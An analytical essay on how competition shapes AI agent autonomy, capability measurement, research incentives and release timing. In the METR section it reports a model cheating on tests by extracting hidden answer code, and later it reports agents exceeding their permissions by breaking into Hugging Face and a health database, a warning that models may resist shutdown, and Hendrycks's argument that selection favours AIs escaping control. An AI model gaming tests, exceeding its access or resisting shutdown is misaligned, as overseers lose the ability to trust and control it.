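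Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, seems to have left GitHub Copilot out of its estimate, since Claude Code, Codex and the independents already add up to the whole $34 billion. Yet a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an investor's survey of large companies, found that Copilot was still their leading coding product and that 65% preferred to buy from suppliers they already used when they could. Spending also overstates how widely programmers have adopted agents, because an agent uses many more tokens than a tool that completes lines.

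### How much autonomy people use

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so even small savings in supervision matter to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest one in a thousand runs went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

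This growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that users had been giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, a developer can sell more autonomy without a more capable model, either by improving the interface or by waiting for customers to trust the product.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off entirely in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. This may reflect growing trust, but users who dislike giving up control may also have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions.

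More experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks its customers carried out later. Still, customers hadn't removed people from most of the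 work, at least by early 2026.

### METR's time horizon and its limits

Use shows how much autonomy people allow. To measure how much a model could handle, researchers often cite the *time horizon* developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

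P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These times measure the difficulty of the tasks, and the models may finish much faster.

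Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate. If b is 1 in the curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but reaches 95% only on tasks of about two hours. In the checkpoint example, a product whose failures take four hours to clean up needs to succeed at least 90% of the time, so its useful horizon would be much shorter than the published one.

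By early 2026 the best models were also too capable for METR's tests to measure precisely. Lee notes that the plausible range for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only five of the 228 test tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Cheating caused a different problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any earlier public model, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated these attempts, the model's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

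METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included work that calls for judgment, which the models did worse on. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful, although newer models did better at designing them than those of a year earlier.

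Models do less well in real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. METR's estimate of the length of task that agents finish about half the time is a working week, which is at least ten times as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. I wouldn't go quite that far, because OpenAI's research is harder to specify than much commercial programming. Success rates within OpenAI also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so customers can probably stop supervising some jobs long before others.

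### Competition as natural selection

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks competition could eventually favour AI systems that escape human control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, none of them specific to living things. Systems must differ from one another (variation), later versions must keep traits from earlier ones (retention), and some traits must help systems spread more than others (differences in success). AI products meet all three conditions because they differ in autonomy, developers build new versions from old ones, and the products that sell get more money and imitators.

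Hendrycks and his co-authors restate the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They expect selection to favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand an AI's influence at people's expense. An AI can have such traits without wishing to harm anyone. For example, an AI would count as selfish if it helped build smarter AIs that people understand less well.

A natural reply is that people choose which AI products exist. Developers design them on purpose, buyers compare them, and governments can forbid some of them. An equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution separates these influences:

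change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The Price equation splits the change in the average autonomy of products into two terms: Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Here z is a product's autonomy, w is the factor by which its customer base grows, and w̄ is the average of w, with each product weighted by its initial number of customers. The covariance term is the change that comes from customers favouring some products over others. The other term is the change that comes from developers altering their own products.

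In a simple example, two products have the same number of customers, but one works for 2 minutes between approvals and the other for 10. If the first gains 10% more customers and the second 50%, the average time between approvals, weighted by customers, rises from 6 minutes to about 6.6. If both developers also add 2 minutes to their products, the average rises by another 2 minutes, about three times as much as it rose from the shift in customers.

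The history of coding tools looks more like design than evolution. A handful of firms watched what sold and deliberately changed their products, whereas biological evolution works on large numbers of random variants. Hendrycks could fairly answer that a developer that kept ten checkpoints while its rivals cut theirs would lose customers, so its choice isn't entirely free. But the law can require every developer to keep the same checkpoints. Airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, for example, but they don't compete by removing one because regulators require two on large passenger jets.

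Deliberate choice works badly for traits that nobody can see. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A customer who picks the agent that passes the most tests may likewise get one that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tests. I think Hendrycks's argument is most useful here, because it doesn't require anyone to want the bad trait.

### What holds autonomy back

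Agents can cost more than the time they save is worth. At $150 an hour, the 27 minutes saved in the checkpoint example are worth $67.50, so an agent that adds more than that to the bill isn't worth using even if it never fails. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, which would pay for 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but its customers might. Карпова reports that when Cursor quietly introduced limits on its Pro plan in 2025, some users left for competitors, even after it apologised and promised refunds.

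METR tried to find the budget beyond which a person becomes cheaper than an AI agent. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and it gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people became cheaper at budgets between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Contestants had already found most of the easy improvements, so agents may compare better with people on ordinary work.

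Companies also have to answer for what their AI products do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about fares. That chatbot only gave advice, but a company whose agent can issue refunds or sign orders risks much larger losses. It may keep a person in charge of those steps even if everything else runs unsupervised.

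In 2026, agents exceeded their permissions in several incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database. It also notes Anthropic's warning to investors that AI models might resist being shut down or conceal information. OpenAI paused some training and moved more researchers to safety. Its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and OpenAI says the growth sped up significantly after the July incident.

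There is little sign that the incidents put customers off. OpenAI's coding and office agents passed 10 million weekly users in July and had about 20 million by late August, according to Huxiu. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and didn't harm OpenAI's customers. They would have more reason to bring back checkpoints if an agent did similar damage to their own systems.

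## What economic theory predicts about rivals and research effort

Before a developer can sell an agent that needs less supervision, it has to pay for research that may fail. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit if it doesn't. Rivals tend to reduce both profits, because they take customers from a firm that doesn't invest and hold down the prices a firm can charge when its research succeeds. Rivalry therefore makes research more attractive only if it reduces the profit from not investing by more than the profit from investing. Economists have found plausible cases where it does and where it doesn't.

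### What a monopolist has to lose

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because its invention replaces something that already earns it money. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

Arrow's argument was about inventions that make production cheaper. Suppose a service costs 6 per unit to provide, and customers buy 10 − p units at price p. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging 8, selling 2 units and earning a profit of 4. If research cuts its cost to 4 per unit, it charges 7, sells 3 units and earns 9, so the invention is worth 5 to the monopolist.

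In a competitive industry, many firms would sell the same service at its cost of 6 and make no profit. If one of them cut its cost to 4 and could stop the others from copying, it would charge just under 6, sell about 4 units and earn about 8. That is less than the monopolist earns after the invention, but it is a larger increase in profit because the competitive firm started with none.

This comparison assumes that nobody threatens the monopolist. If an outsider would make the discovery when the monopolist didn't, the outsider would undercut the monopolist and take all its customers. The monopolist would then earn 9 if it made the discovery and nothing if it didn't, so it would have slightly more reason to pay for the research than the outsider, who stands to gain 8. A credible threat can therefore remove the replacement effect before the rival has sold anything.

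Gilbert warns that Arrow's result doesn't carry over directly to new products. Competitors that sell different products usually make some profit, so they also have existing profits that a new product could replace. A monopolist can also keep selling its old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices. This can make a new product worth more to the monopolist than to a competitor.

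The replacement effect appears in AI, as when customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly for work they had been giving its predecessor, at nearly the same price. A secure monopolist would have gained little from such a launch, but Anthropic had competitors and might have lost some of that work to OpenAI or Google without it.

### Why research may need market power

Twenty years before Arrow, Joseph Schumpeter took almost the opposite view, that large firms with some market power were responsible for much of the progress in living standards. A firm in a perfectly competitive market can't expect to recover the cost of its research if rivals copy the result and drive the price down to the cost of production. Schumpeter was willing to accept the waste from temporary monopolies because the prospect of winning one may be what makes firms innovate.

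Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that the two views are compatible. Research pays if a better product wins profitable sales from rivals, which he calls *contestability*. It also pays more if the innovator keeps a larger part of the value it creates, which he calls *appropriability*. High switching costs leave few sales contestable, and quick copying by rivals leaves the innovator with little of that value. Firms would therefore have the strongest incentive to do research in a market where customers can switch easily but rivals can't easily copy. In AI, switching and copying both seem fairly easy, at least among the software firms on OpenRouter.

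In his survey, Gilbert similarly concludes that competition generally increases the incentive to innovate when the inventor has exclusive rights to its discovery. Without such rights, competition can reduce research because several firms can find and use the same method, and each gets a smaller share of the benefit. In studies of actual industries, he found little evidence that monopoly or high concentration promotes innovation in new products, and some evidence that such innovation thrives in more competitive markets. Large firms have a modest advantage in improving their production processes, since they can spread a cost saving over more output.

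These complications have influenced policy. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms working on enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, cited the lack of any general causal relationship between competition and innovation. Shapiro agrees there is none, but thinks authorities know enough to presume that merging the only two firms in a line of research will slow that research. The firms could rebut this presumption by showing that the merger improved their ability to do the research or profit from it. A merger of two leading AI developers would also raise the question of whether it would slow research.

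### A race with one prize

AI developers often pursue the same improvement at the same time. Economists analyse this as a *patent race*, in which several firms look for one discovery and only the first to find it gets the prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) worked out how the number of firms affects how much each spends on research.

Each firm spends x per period and makes the discovery at rate h(x), so its chance of success in a very short time dt is h(x)dt. Its rivals together succeed at rate a. The race is therefore still open at time t with probability e^(−(a + h(x))t). While it is open, the firm pays x per period and earns h(x)V on average, where V is the value of the prize. If r is the discount rate, a payment at time t is worth e^(−rt) times as much today. Adding up all future periods gives

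expected profit = ∫₀^∞ (h(x)V − x)e^(−(r + a + h(x))t) dt = (h(x)V − x) / (r + a + h(x))

The rivals' success rate a appears next to the discount rate r, so rivals affect the firm just as impatience does. A firm with rivals does better to spend more now because the prize may be gone next year, while a lone firm can spend slowly without that risk. Lee and Wilde proved that the best level of spending rises with a as long as extra spending brings diminishing returns.

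To see how large the effect can be, let h(x) be √x, V be 2 and r be 0.1. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero gives

x = 2(r + a)(1 − √x)

With n identical firms, each firm's rivals succeed at a combined rate of a = (n − 1)√x. Solving the two equations together gives the following results.

| Laboratories | Each firm's spending per period | Each firm's expected profit | Expected wait, separate firms | Expected wait, one owner of all laboratories |
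|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.47 |

The discovery arrives almost four times as early with two firms as with one. Part of that gain comes from having two laboratories try independently, which a monopolist could also pay for. The last column shows the wait if it did. With two laboratories, a monopolist would wait 1.85 periods, and rivalry accounts for the drop from there to 0.72.

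Expected profits fall quickly as more firms enter, which limits how many will take part. Lee and Wilde also included a fixed cost of entering the race. If that cost were 0.5 in this example, two firms would enter, but a third would stay out because it could expect to earn only 0.38.

Their article revised an earlier one of the same name, in which Loury (1979) had concluded that each firm spends less as more firms compete. The two disagree because they treat the cost of research differently. In Loury's version a firm pays for all its research at the start, so its expected profit is

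h(x)V / (r + a + h(x)) − x

and it gets nothing back if a rival wins. Each additional rival makes it less likely that the money will pay off. In Lee and Wilde's version, the firm stops paying as soon as anyone makes the discovery.

With the same numbers as before, a lone firm in Loury's race spends only 0.16, because it has no reason to hurry. Each firm spends 0.25 when there are two, 0.21 when there are three and 0.18 when there are four. The expected wait for the discovery still falls, from 1.0 periods with two firms to 0.72 with three and 0.59 with four, because the additional laboratories more than make up for the cuts at each one. More rivals could therefore lead a developer to spend less while the industry as a whole moves faster.

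AI research has both kinds of cost. A developer can move its researchers to another project within days, as in Lee and Wilde's race, but it may have to commit to computing capacity years ahead, which is closer to Loury's. A developer that loses one round can still use the same chips to train its next model, so it doesn't lose the whole investment.

### How AI differs from a patent race

AI developers compete repeatedly, and none wins a lasting prize. GPT-4's clear lead, for example, disappeared in a little over a year. The prize also stays at 2 in both versions of the race, however many rivals take part, whereas rivals in AI can push down the price of the winning product.

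In Lee and Wilde's race, such a fall in the prize can cancel out much of the extra effort. If a second firm's arrival cut the prize from 2 to 1, each firm would spend about 0.13 per period, the same as a lone firm pursuing the full prize. The two firms would still finish sooner than one owner with two laboratories, after 1.39 periods instead of 1.85. The prize would have to fall to about 0.74 before they finished no sooner than the single owner.

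Rivalry therefore speeds up research in this example unless it cuts the prize by more than about 63%. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen. Applying the comparison to AI would require knowing how much more a developer would earn from a better model if nobody could soon match it. Anthropic's recent operating profit shows that rivals haven't reduced the prize to nothing, but we can't tell from it how much larger the profit would have been without them.

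Copying is likely to reduce the prize further. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that secrecy or patents can keep competitors out of generative AI for long. They expect lasting advantages to come from *complementary assets*, the other things a firm needs to profit from a discovery, such as computing power, the systems that serve models to users, private training data, and the data that users generate. A developer with these assets can profit from a method that somebody else found, so it has less reason to be the first to discover something, though it might still spend heavily on AI.

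Azoulay and colleagues predicted that control of such assets would leave a few large firms in charge of the most general models and limit newcomers to building applications. So far the market has been more open than they predicted, although only a handful of developers compete at the frontier.

Past research also gives a firm no advantage in Loury's or Lee and Wilde's model of a race. A laboratory that has worked on a problem for five years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that started today with the same budget. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that such a race can't have a leader. When past research does help, the firm in second place gives up unless it has some way to jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

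AI developers build on their own code, data and experience, but newcomers such as Musk's xAI have caught up. The second-best developer also has less reason to give up than a firm trailing in a patent race, because it can still sell its model. All these theories leave out the possibility of saving time by doing less safety work.

### Close rivals and distant ones

A rival level with the leader may respond to competition differently from one far behind. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors explained how this difference could produce an *inverted U*, in which more competition first increases innovation and then reduces it. They found some evidence of this pattern in a comparison of profit margins and patents across British industries.

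In one economic model, each industry has two firms that are either level in technology or one step apart. Competition is more intense when level firms collude less, which lowers their profits. This gives level firms more reason to get ahead, because the leader escapes the price war, but it gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, because it would then enter that price war. The leader does no research because a larger lead wouldn't increase its profits.

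The best technology therefore advances only when the firms are level. Suppose each firm innovates at rate n when they are level, and a firm that has fallen behind catches up at rate m. Over a long period, the firms are level for a share m/(m + 2n) of the time, and the best technology advances at an average rate of 2n times this share.

In the example below, the leader earns 10 and the firm behind it earns nothing. Each firm's rate of success is a tenth of the profit it would gain from moving up a step, and copying adds 0.8 to the rate of the firm behind.

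| Profit of each level firm | n, for each level firm | m, for a firm behind | Share of time level | Frontier steps per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (they collude) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 57% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 44% | 0.62 |
| 0 (price war) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 29% | 0.57 |

Evenly matched firms put the most effort into research during a price war. But a price war also gives a firm that falls behind little reason to catch up, so rivals are seldom evenly matched. The frontier therefore advances fastest when competition is moderate.

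This is difficult to test on real industries because those with intense competition differ from the others in many ways. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues therefore tested it in two laboratory experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). Participants could pay for research that, if successful, moved their technology up one step. The team varied competition by changing how much two firms earned when they were at the same level, with lower earnings meaning more competition.

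In an experiment, more competition led participants who were level with their rivals to invest significantly more, and those who were behind to invest less. This is good evidence that people respond to these incentives as the theory assumes, because the experimenters controlled how much competition there was. However, the experiment can't show whether AI developers face the same incentives.

The leading AI developers are often roughly level, and the lead changes often. On this theory, more intense competition should make these developers spend more on research. It should discourage developers further behind, who may do better selling cheaper models than trying to reach the frontier.

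The assumption that a leader stops innovating fits AI badly. Customers will pay more for a larger lead, and a developer that stops improving its product can lose first place within weeks. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) used a version of the model in which the leader could keep innovating. With products that don't last, competition still spurred level firms to innovate and discouraged those behind, but it also made the leader innovate faster, and the inverted U disappeared.

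### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon focused on personal computer processors. Intel and AMD sold 95% of them, and speed tests directly measure how much the processors improved. Performance doubled roughly every seven quarters between 1993 and 2004, the period the study covers.

The two economists used prices, sales, performance and research spending to estimate how much buyers valued a faster chip and how efficiently each company turned research into better chips. They then simulated the industry with and without AMD. In the simulation, quality improves in steps of about 20%, and firms that spend more on research are more likely to move up a step. A firm that is behind advances more easily because it can learn from the leader.

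| Simulated industry | Average rate of innovation, in steps per quarter |
|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 |
| Two firms identical to Intel | 0.501 |
| A planner maximising the benefit to society | 0.869 |

Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimate that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not had to compete with AMD, but that prices would have been 50% higher, leaving customers worse off by about $12 billion a year.

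Much of the result arises because processors hardly wear out, so Intel always competed with the chips it had already sold. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, and the average owner upgraded every 3.3 years. A monopolist that stopped improving its chips would soon run out of buyers. It would also profit more from each upgrade than a firm with a rival, because it could charge more. Competition from AMD gave Intel another reason to improve its chips but reduced the profit from doing so. A rival as strong as Intel would have competed even harder on price, which explains why two equal firms innovated more slowly still.

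In the simulation, Intel without its rival would have spent $1.67 billion per quarter on research, twice as much as the two firms spent together. But chips would have improved only 4.2% faster, partly because each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. A developer's research budget can therefore be a poor guide to how fast its products improve.

A difference of 4.2% is small for an estimate that depends on many assumptions about how firms and customers behave. The study is better evidence that AMD didn't speed up innovation much than that AMD slowed Intel down. Goettler and Gordon also found that innovation would have been fastest, 4.8% above its actual rate, if AMD had been shut out of half the market. This again suggests that some competition can be better for innovation than none or as much as possible.

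### Do AI subscriptions work like chips?

A ChatGPT subscriber would have to keep paying for access even if OpenAI stopped improving its models, whereas the owner of an old Intel processor could go on using it for free. OpenAI can also withdraw old models, as it did with GPT-4o, but Intel couldn't take back the chips it had sold. Subscriptions and pay-per-token access therefore mostly lack the pressure that would have kept Intel innovating as a monopolist.

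A monopolist could still profit from improving a subscription if customers would pay more for a better model or use it more. But it would compare that gain with the income it already had, so Arrow's replacement effect would still apply. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation, a monopolist whose products became worthless every quarter would eventually stop innovating. This result depends on their assumption that the alternative to buying the monopolist's product improves whenever it would otherwise fall more than a fixed distance behind.

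Rivalry isn't always more useful when products don't last. When Goettler and Gordon modeled chips that lost up to 20% of their quality each quarter, innovation fell with or without a rival, and it fell faster with one. Customers who will use a product only briefly gain less by choosing the better one, so a firm wins less business from its rival by improving.

Their other results give more reason to expect that rivalry speeds up AI progress. Two firms innovate faster than one when the market is growing rapidly, as the AI market is, or when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Many programmers seem to be such buyers, but people who use AI for translation seem content with cheaper, weaker models.

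Imitation could reverse this prediction. In the simulation, two firms innovated up to 11.2% faster than one when each could learn a moderate amount from the other. When learning from the leader was very easy, being ahead brought too little reward, and the monopolist innovated faster. Without learning, a firm that fell seven steps behind gave up, and the leader then did less research too. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so AI may be closer to the case where learning is very easy, though a four-month lead can still be worth a lot in such a fast-growing market.

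Open models are also the AI products most like Intel's old chips, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it for as long as it has computers to run it on, whatever the developer later sells. Even a monopolist in closed models would have to offer something good enough that customers would pay for it instead of using an open model.

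## How developers time releases in response to rivals

Producing a better model takes months or years, but a developer can change the launch date of an existing one within days. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the Arena voting leaderboard, told Reuters in a report carried by TechCentral that each time Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa".

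The table lists the best-known cases in which one developer seemed to respond to a rival's move, with the number of days from that move until the public could use the response.

| Rival's move | Apparent answer | Days | State of the answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot, mid-November 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | About 14 | Underlying model trained months earlier |
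| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Google's Bard, 21 March 2023 | 111 | Built on a model from 2021 |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 11 | Finished before R1 came out |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 | Months of work already done |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 0 | Finished |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, by 24 July 2026 | 8 at most | Not public, but too soon for a new model |
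| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 8 | Not public, but too soon for a new model |

### ChatGPT and Bard

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude chatbot in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. OpenAI had its own chat projects and had considered a March 2023 launch for an assistant with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, so most of the expensive work was already done.

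This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters more than three years after the events. If they remember correctly, a developer released its chatbot to the public three or four months early because of competition from a rival whose product was not on sale at the time.

ChatGPT then put Google under similar pressure. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and moved teams onto AI products. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of Bing that used an OpenAI model. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, a model Google had presented in May 2021. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, just over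 a year after ChatGPT came out.

### OpenAI's answers to DeepSeek and Gemini

DeepSeek's R1 performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists R1's price as $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

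Altman called R1 impressive and promised to "pull up some releases", but OpenAI had already planned to launch o3-mini. It previewed the model in December, and on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said it would ship in about two weeks, which it did. His announcement on 23 January that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini is a better sign of a response. Taboga also counts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models as part of the American response, but they didn't appear until August, 197 days after R1.

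OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, after Gemini 3 Pro beat its models on major benchmarks. Sam Altman moved staff from other planned products to ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 late that month, so the code red brought the release forward by perhaps two weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been working on the release for months, though she called the extra resources helpful.

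Responding to a rival took much longer when it required new research. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Reuters reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved researchers to the same approach around the end of that year. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out 165 days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's release changed what Anthropic worked on as well as when it released the result.

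### Launches in 2026

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils New AI Model As OpenAI Rivalry Heats Up* describes the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, along with Frontier, a platform for business agents. A model can't be trained in a few hours, but either company could have changed its release date in response to the other.

The shared date could also be a coincidence. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI released a flagship model about every 35 days (25 weekdays) and Anthropic about every 29 days. If each company picked weekdays at random, they would share a launch day about once every two years.

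The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike R1, it wasn't especially cheap. Running all the index tests cost 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text less than half as fast.

Taboga found that the S&P 500 share index fell by 1.5% around the launches of both R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Around K3's launch in July 2026, Nvidia fell by only 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Taboga's explanation is that R1 suggested AI might be much cheaper to make, whereas K3 added another competitor at existing prices. He doesn't claim that the launches caused all of these losses. Companies were reporting their results at the time, and in July the war between the United States and Iran was escalating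 again.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3, and it went to the top of the index. The release may not have been the response to Moonshot that it looks like, since Anthropic already had a model on sale that beat K3 and was nearly due for a launch. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) dates Claude Sonnet 5 to 30 June, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, had results for Opus 5 by 24 July. The two releases were therefore at most 24 days apart, which is close to Anthropic's usual interval. K3 also put less pressure on rivals than its test scores suggested, because Moonshot couldn't serve all the customers it attracted and soon paused new subscriptions.

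November was busier. TecAdmin reports that Google released three Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra so soon after Claude Fable 5.2 that, again, it could not have trained a new model in response.

OpenAI may also have been responding to Anthropic on price. Anthropic had just cut Fable's rates by 20%. According to FORSMILE, OpenAI charged Fable's new rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were also 20% lower than those for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can change a price on the morning of a launch, so OpenAI had time to match the cut, but both companies could have planned their cuts earlier.

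OpenAI may also have considered investors when it chose the release date for GPT-6.2. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*, points out that the model came out two days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. However, he gives no evidence that OpenAI moved the date, and early reviewers disliked the model.

### The choice between waiting and going first

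A developer that waits can sell a better model, but a rival may win the customers first. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models this choice as a game, building on 1985 work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

Two firms start work at the same moment, and each chooses a time t to release its only model. The firm's profit is

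e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where q(t) is the quality the model has reached, v is what that quality is worth to customers, r is the discount rate and s is the firm's share of the market. The first firm to release gets a share α, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, they get half each.

In Qi's worked example, quality is worth 1 − e^(−t) at time t, so it rises quickly at first and then levels off at 1. The discount rate is 0.1, and the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A monopolist would release at t = ln 11, or 2.40, when the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality and further improvement is no longer worth the delay.

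With a rival, each firm compares going first with going second. A firm that goes second has no reason to hurry, because its share is fixed at 30%. It waits until 2.40 and earns 0.3 × 0.715, or 0.215. A firm that goes first at time t earns

0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

which reaches 0.215 at t = 0.38. If a firm planned to go first at 0.50, its rival would do better to release at 0.49, and the first firm would then prefer 0.48. This continues until 0.38, when going first is no longer better than going second. The bigger the reward for being first, the earlier the first release.

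| First firm's share | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 8% |

The race hurts both firms. If they could agree to release together at 2.40, each would earn 0.358 instead of 0.215. But each would be tempted to release slightly earlier than agreed and take 70% of the market.

More competitors make the race worse. With a third firm, the two later firms get 15% each, and the first release moves from 0.38 to 0.17. This result assumes that the first firm keeps 70% however many rivals follow.

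Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 and that this explains why AI launches cluster. He cites November 2025, when xAI's Grok 4.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Qi says these four releases came within six days, but the dates he lists run from the 12th to the 24th.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the model. If both firms released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn 0.153 each, but either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40, after the other has released. The model therefore predicts releases about two periods apart.

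The launches move closer together if the second firm also loses customers while it waits. Suppose its share after a delay of w is 0.3 × e^(−0.5w). The first firm then releases at 0.18 and the second at 0.98, which cuts the gap between them from 2.0 periods to 0.8. The gap shrinks further if customers leave faster. Losing customers is a more plausible reason to respond quickly, since those who switch to a rival may become used to its product if the developer waits too long.

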